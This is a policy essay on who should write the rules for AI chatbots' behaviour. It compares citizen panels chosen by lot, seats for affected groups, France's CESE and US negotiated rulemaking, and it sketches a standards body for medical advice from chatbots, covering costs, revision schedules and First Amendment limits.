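When OpenAI revised its Model Spec's principles on teenagers in August 2026, the people it had surveyed a year earlier had no reason to notice or object. Randomly chosen participants usually stop being involved after a weekend, while companies keep revising their standards. A union or patients' association can assign someone to follow the changes for years.

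Organisers can call participants back. France's climate convention met again to grade the government. Of the roughly 1,000 people in OpenAI's 2025 study, 685 returned for a later test of the criteria, so the company could also have asked them to check its proposed changes. Stanford's lab has promised calls with participants in all of Meta's past forums to explain what Meta did with their advice, though such calls do not let participants reopen any decisions.

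### Small minorities

Chance alone can leave a small group out of a panel. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, the probability that a random panel of *n* people includes none of its members is 0.99ⁿ. For an assembly of 100 people, this is about 37 per cent. A survey of 1,000 would include around ten members of the group. Their views could be noticed if someone reads their comments, but they would be too few to affect an average much.

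Deliberation can help, since one persuasive person may change the minds of seven or eight others in a small group. The Americans who wrote Anthropic's public constitution also supported a rule for people with disabilities, though most of them presumably had none. Majorities are often willing to protect a minority when its needs are familiar. They are less likely to think of an autistic teenager distressed by a chatbot's sudden change of tone, because few of them will have heard of the problem.

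Organisers can recruit more people from small groups, but they then have to decide which groups qualify, and this removes part of the lottery's appeal.

### Whether anyone has to listen

Public participation exercises rarely bind their sponsors. OpenAI's staff could refuse proposals that many participants liked, and Meta chooses which effects of its forums to report. In 2025 Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, but its account of the 2024 forum still lists no product changes (*Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*).

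Some critics think it would be worse if sponsors did follow the panels' advice. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, calls such panels a "shortcut" because everyone else is expected to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and cannot remove. On this view, a thousand randomly chosen users would have no more right than OpenAI's staff to dictate the Model Spec to the other billion. Ireland met this objection on abortion by holding a referendum, in which every voter could vote against the assembly's advice. An AI company could let its users vote on a few major rules, but it would face the problems ICANN had with fake voters, low turnout and campaigns by organised groups.

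A sponsor can also commit to answering recommendations while keeping the final say. Belgium's German-speaking parliament has to discuss its assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. OpenAI did something similar informally when it explained why it had rejected a proposal for tailored political content. If it promised in advance to answer every proposal by a fixed date, and let participants reply in public, it would find inconvenient advice harder to ignore.

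## Combining group seats with public participation

Groups with seats can keep track of a standard for years, while people chosen by lot resemble the public more closely. A rule-making body could use both, along with independent experts, and assign each the questions it can answer best.

### Four kinds of question

Suppose a hospital posts a biopsy report online late in the evening, and the patient pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether it means cancer. Anyone writing a standard for the chatbot's reply faces four kinds of question:

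- facts about harm and feasibility, such as how often the model misreads biopsy reports
- norms of a trade, such as how doctors and nurses break bad news
- trade-offs between values, such as how to weigh a person's wish to know at once against the risk of finding out alone at midnight
- checks on compliance, such as whether the released model follows the standard

Independent experts have the best claim to settle the facts, because they can test a model on thousands of old reports and their income does not depend on the result. They still need help deciding what to test. A cancer nurse might tell them that some patients take "positive" on a report to mean good news. The main objection is that few experts are fully independent, since developers hold much of the data and pay for much of the research. Someone who distrusts the experts might prefer to let rival groups challenge each other's figures,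 as the two sides do in court.

Seats for a profession make most sense when a body is setting the norms of that trade, because practitioners know many rules that nobody has written down. But practitioners can be wrong about what their clients need. In 1961 Donald Oken, an American psychiatrist, reported that about 90 per cent of doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When other researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Doctors on a standards body in 1961 would probably have written rules that favoured withholding the diagnosis.

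Selection by lot suits trade-offs between values. No one learns from training how much a sleepless night matters compared with a day's delay, and randomly chosen panel members have no fees to protect. Cancer patients might reply that they have far more at stake than a few dozen mostly healthy strangers. Others would leave such choices to elected legislators, whom voters can remove.

Experts should also run the compliance tests, but affected groups often have more reason to keep looking for problems. The association in Pau Brasil, for example, discovered that 200 families had not received their payments. A group could therefore have the right to demand an audit, which independent experts would carry out. Developers could fairly object that a profession threatened by AI might demand audits constantly, so the body would need to limit the number.

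People will also disagree about which questions are technical. Whether a 2 per cent error rate is acceptable, for example, depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy person, even though the question sounds technical. A developer could keep such a question away from the public panel by persuading the body to treat it as technical, so any participant should be able to challenge the classification.

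### France's reformed council

France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which advises the government and parliament, has combined group seats with selection by lot. *Rapport d'information* (Labaronne, 2025), a report for the National Assembly's finance committee, lists how the council's 175 seats are divided. Employees have 52, and companies, farmers, craftspeople, the professions and similar groups have another 52. Associations and groups concerned with social and regional cohesion have 45, and environmental groups have 26.

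A 2021 law also made France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) responsible for public consultations. *Rapport d'information* (Bilhac, 2023), a Senate report, describes several forms of consultation, including large citizens' conventions and smaller groups of citizens who join one of the council's working groups or work alongside it. Citizens who join a working group do so for a specific task and only in an advisory role, according to the CESE, so the organised groups keep all the votes.

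The conventions have attracted more attention. The latest, on how to organise children's time, brought together 133 people for 21 days and published 20 proposals in November 2025 (Charbonnier, 2025, *Les temps de l'enfant*). An earlier one, on the end of life, reported in April 2023. The government then drafted a bill on assisted dying, and the National Assembly passed a version in May 2025.

Such conventions are expensive. Bilhac put the cost of the end-of-life convention at €4.7 million, more than the council's €4.2 million budget for all its work with citizens that year. The convention also occupied two-thirds of the council's staff. Bilhac worried that the facilitators, who help write the final report, could influence its conclusions. Bilhac's report recommended that council members make up only a third of the committee that runs a convention, and that citizens always have places on it.

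Adding citizens has not made the council powerful. Labaronne counted about 22 opinions a year, judged them too few and not very influential, and noted that some members of parliament want to abolish the council. However, Labaronne wanted the citizens' conventions to continue. When the national auditors made similar criticisms, the CESE (2025) replied that it had carried out a deep reform at no extra cost to the state. These figures do not show whether the citizens who joined working groups improved the opinions they worked on, which would be the most useful thing for an AI standards body to know.

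### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

American agencies normally publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone, and then issue the final rule. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency first tries to agree on the draft with a committee of the groups the rule would affect. *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) explains the procedure, which Congress approved in 1990.

1. The head of the agency decides whether negotiation is in the public interest. One consideration is whether the rule would affect only a limited number of identifiable interests.
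2. The agency publishes a list of those interests and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who would be significantly affected and feels left out can apply for a place.
3. A committee, normally of up to 25 people and including someone from the agency, looks for a consensus. This means unanimity, unless all the members agree to accept less.
4. The agency usually adopts the agreed text as its draft, but it does not have to.
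5. The public comments, the agency issues the final rule, and courts can review it like any other.

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found little sign of either. By the end of 1996, agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, out of nearly 48,000 final rules. Twelve came from the Environmental Protection Agency and took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 for a set of the agency's more substantial rules. Even this small difference disappeared when Coglianese included three negotiations that were still unfinished.

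Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated EPA rules in court, Coglianese reports, while Schuck and Kochevar give a rate of 35 per cent for the agency's other rules. The difference could easily be luck, because if each negotiated rule had a 35 per cent chance of a lawsuit, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about one time in five. But the figures do not support the promise of fewer lawsuits.

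Groups inside and outside the committee challenged a rule on cleaner petrol. The American Petroleum Institute, which had a seat, sued within ten days of the final rule. A trade association of fuel transporters sued later, objecting that the rule made its members liable for other companies' fuel. The agency had overlooked the transporters, so they had no representative on the committee.

Supporters replied that Coglianese had measured the wrong things. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, summarise interviews with people who had taken part in negotiated or ordinary EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied, said they had learned more and thought the rules were better. Their satisfaction remained higher after the researchers allowed for how much each person's organisation had gained. Groups had about as much influence on the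 agency in both processes, but small organisations found negotiation especially costly.

Langbein had helped to run the original study, and the EPA supported the research, so neither was neutral. Still, 95 per cent of the negotiators named something they disliked, which suggests that they were not just being polite. Schuck and Kochevar quote Coglianese's reply that a rule can please everyone who negotiated it and be bad for everybody else. That seems right. The interviews are good evidence that negotiation helps participants to learn and to accept a rule, but weak evidence that the rule is good.

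William Funk, a law professor, objected that negotiators treat scientific data as bargaining chips and that the agency then presents their deal as the result of careful analysis. This is a strong reason to keep questions of fact out of the negotiations.

Schuck, who had proposed the idea in 1979, and Kochevar think negotiation works best with a moderate number of easily identified groups whose interests clearly conflict. They count the talks on relicensing four dams on a Maine river as a success. Those talks involved the paper company that owned the dams, environmental groups and the authorities. Their example of failure is the negotiation of school regulations under the No Child Left Behind Act, which affected nearly every family in the country. Groups sued over who got seats on the committee. Negotiating a standard for software that transcribes medical appointments would be like the dam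 talks, while negotiating a whole model specification would be much more like the school case.

Few US agencies now choose to negotiate rules. Agencies set up 63 negotiating committees from 1991 to 1999 but only 22 over the next eight years. Congress had required 11 of the 13 further negotiations announced by April 2013.

### Participation in one domain at a time

Members of the public can give more useful advice about a particular use of AI than about AI in general. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-school teacher. The teacher has little basis for judging whether a model should prioritise being respectful or conveying clear intentions, but could say a great deal about a tutoring tool for their own classroom.

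Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts to involve outsiders in shaping foundation models, which are general models that others adapt to many uses. They found that most attempts only consulted people. They attribute this "participatory ceiling" partly to companies having little reason to share control, and partly to the aim of building one model for every setting.

One proposal would add a layer, called the subfloor, between the general model and each finished product. Non-profits, local governments or unions could own this layer, which would cover one domain, such as clinical care. For a tool that transcribes and summarises medical appointments, patients' organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to train a shared model further, and list risks, such as harm to Black mothers, for auditors to check. Each hospital would then decide with its own patients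 and staff whether to use the tool, and a small clinic would not have to repeat all the testing.

This plan has the same advantage as Cole's separate bodies for separate functions. But it rests more on argument than evidence, because the cases are hypothetical. Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field and offered them as starting points for trials.

It also leaves a gap, because an adapted model inherits many of the general model's faults, and many people with medical questions ask a general chatbot and never see a hospital's tool. A medical body could reach those people only if the general model's developer adopted its rules. In their journalism example, Suresh and colleagues suggest that a media workers' union could gain bargaining power by combining its members' copyright claims, then negotiate a single licence with developers. Doctors and patients have no such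 claims over most medical knowledge, though hospitals can refuse to buy a product.

### A standard for medical advice

A body writing a standard for medical advice from chatbots could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom the body excludes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose rules | Four clinicians and four patients, chosen by their own organisations | Nobody, but all declare their income and funding | The body pays the patients and covers the clinicians' shifts |
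| Advise on feasibility | Two developers | Nobody | The developers |
| Test the proposals | Independent evaluators | Anyone a developer or medical association has recently paid | The body |
| Vote on disputed trade-offs | Sixty adults chosen by lot | Developers' staff and investors, and working clinicians | The body pays for time, travel and childcare |
| Audit released models | Evaluators, on their own initiative or at a group's request | The same people as for testing | The body |

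The clinicians might include a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, and one of the patients' seats could go to a clinic for uninsured people. All the developers would pay a yearly levy, fixed in advance, so that none could cut the budget after losing an argument.

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave the body without the knowledge it needs. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts be a minority in groups that write clinical guidelines, and that the chair have none. The chatbot body could be stricter about votes because it has a separate panel to cast them. Clinicians would not vote on a rule that sends users to doctors, because they could earn more from it. The body would lose some of what a sympathetic committee might learn, but testing can replace part of it.

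The body would adopt a rule when the clinicians and patients agreed on it and the tests found no serious harm. The two groups could still agree on a rule that leaves other people worse off, so any 20 members of the panel should be able to call for a vote.

Doctors and patients are likely to disagree about the biopsy report. Doctors might want the chatbot to explain the medical terms but leave the diagnosis to them, while many patients would want an answer from the chatbot. Bryan Steitz and colleagues surveyed 8,139 patients who had looked up test results online at four American medical centres, and reported in 2023 that 96 per cent wanted results immediately, even before a doctor had seen them. Patients who don't use the online service may be less keen.

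The evaluators would first measure how often the model misread such reports. The panel would then hear from both sides and choose between written options, including any compromise. A compromise might have the chatbot ask whether the person wants to know now, then answer plainly and explain how to reach a nurse that night. The winning option would apply for a year. The doctors could publish a dissent and bring new evidence at the next review, but they could not block the rule.

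Doctors who kept losing might leave and advise patients not to trust the chatbot. This risk gives the panel a reason to take them seriously, and is smaller than the risk of letting them veto a competitor. The cost of the panel seems manageable. France's convention on the end of life, which had 184 members and met for 27 days, cost about €950 per person per day. At that rate, 60 people meeting for four days a year would cost roughly €230,000, though the cost of organisers would not fall in proportion to the panel's size.

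### When a company has the last word

Combining group seats with public participation would achieve little if a developer could ignore the result. The weakest useful commitment is a duty to reply. When Meta set up the Oversight Board, it agreed to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days, although it can reject them, and to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. A developer could make similar promises about a medical standard, and in the United States it might face a claim of deceiving consumers if it broke them. But it could withdraw those promises unless they were part of a contract that another party would enforce.

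Signatories to the EU's code of practice describe their models' intended behaviour to the AI Office. If a company's advertisements or safety tests suggest an intention that its description leaves out, Chan thinks the office should ask whether the omission was deliberate. That would help with supervision, but the code gives outsiders limited help because it does not oblige a company to tell patients why it rejected their proposal.

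Buyers may have more influence. A group of hospitals could agree to buy models only from developers that follow the medical standard or at least answer the panel in writing. This would work better for products sold to hospitals than for free chatbots, whose users rarely bargain together.

### Keeping up with revisions

Negotiated rules took an average of 835 days across all the American agencies Coglianese studied. OpenAI's Model Spec changes much faster, and Chan's brief links to versions from April, October and December 2025. Chan also counts more than 30 principles in it, which could conflict with one another in hundreds of ways, too many for any public panel to discuss.

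A body could keep up with rule changes by sorting them by urgency and importance. The clinicians and patients with seats would see every draft and could approve minor clarifications within days. They would refer disputes to the panel, which would meet a few times a year to settle them. If a model started giving dangerous advice about doses, the developer could change the rule at once, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless the body confirmed it. Without a time limit, a company could keep any unpopular change in place by calling it urgent.

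A standing panel would also need new members regularly. People who serve for years learn more about AI but become less like the public they came from, and developers have more time to win them over. Replacing a third of the members every year would be a reasonable compromise.

### The First Amendment

An American government could try to settle who has the final say by making the standard compulsory, but free-speech law limits what it can dictate. McMullan and Frazier compare a model specification to a mission statement and a chainsaw manual. Courts would strongly protect the mission statement because it expresses a company's views, but the government can regulate the manual more easily because it mostly explains how to use a tool. A specification contains both kinds of text. For instance, OpenAI's allows some white lies while Anthropic's almost entirely forbids them, and McMullan and Frazier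 regard each choice as an expression of the company's values.

Courts presume that a law regulating what people say is unconstitutional unless it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. A fair drafting process would probably not make a similar law about AI constitutional. If a state ordered OpenAI to insert a passage on white lies written by 60 randomly chosen citizens, it would still be putting words into the company's document.

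The government's best reply is that a specification is a set of working instructions for a machine, even though it is written in English. In 2001, a federal appeals court applied a more lenient test to a law about the function of computer code. McMullan and Frazier doubt this argument would succeed for rules about honesty, but think it might for practical ones, such as requiring a model to make clear that it is not a licensed lawyer.

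Legislators could more easily defend a law that regulated what a chatbot does and left the company to decide how to write its specification. For example, they could ban chatbots from posing as doctors and let developers use the medical body's standard as one way to comply. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have suggested that all specifications share a small core, covering matters such as obeying the law and not causing mass destruction, and that companies be free to choose the rest. McMullan and Frazier think the government could more easily justify requiring such a core.

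A legal duty for companies to publish their reasons for rejecting a panel's advice may be hard to impose. The government's power to require disclosure covers purely factual and uncontroversial information, and these reasons are opinions, so a company might challenge the law. A public hospital could still ask for the reasons as a condition of buying the company's model.
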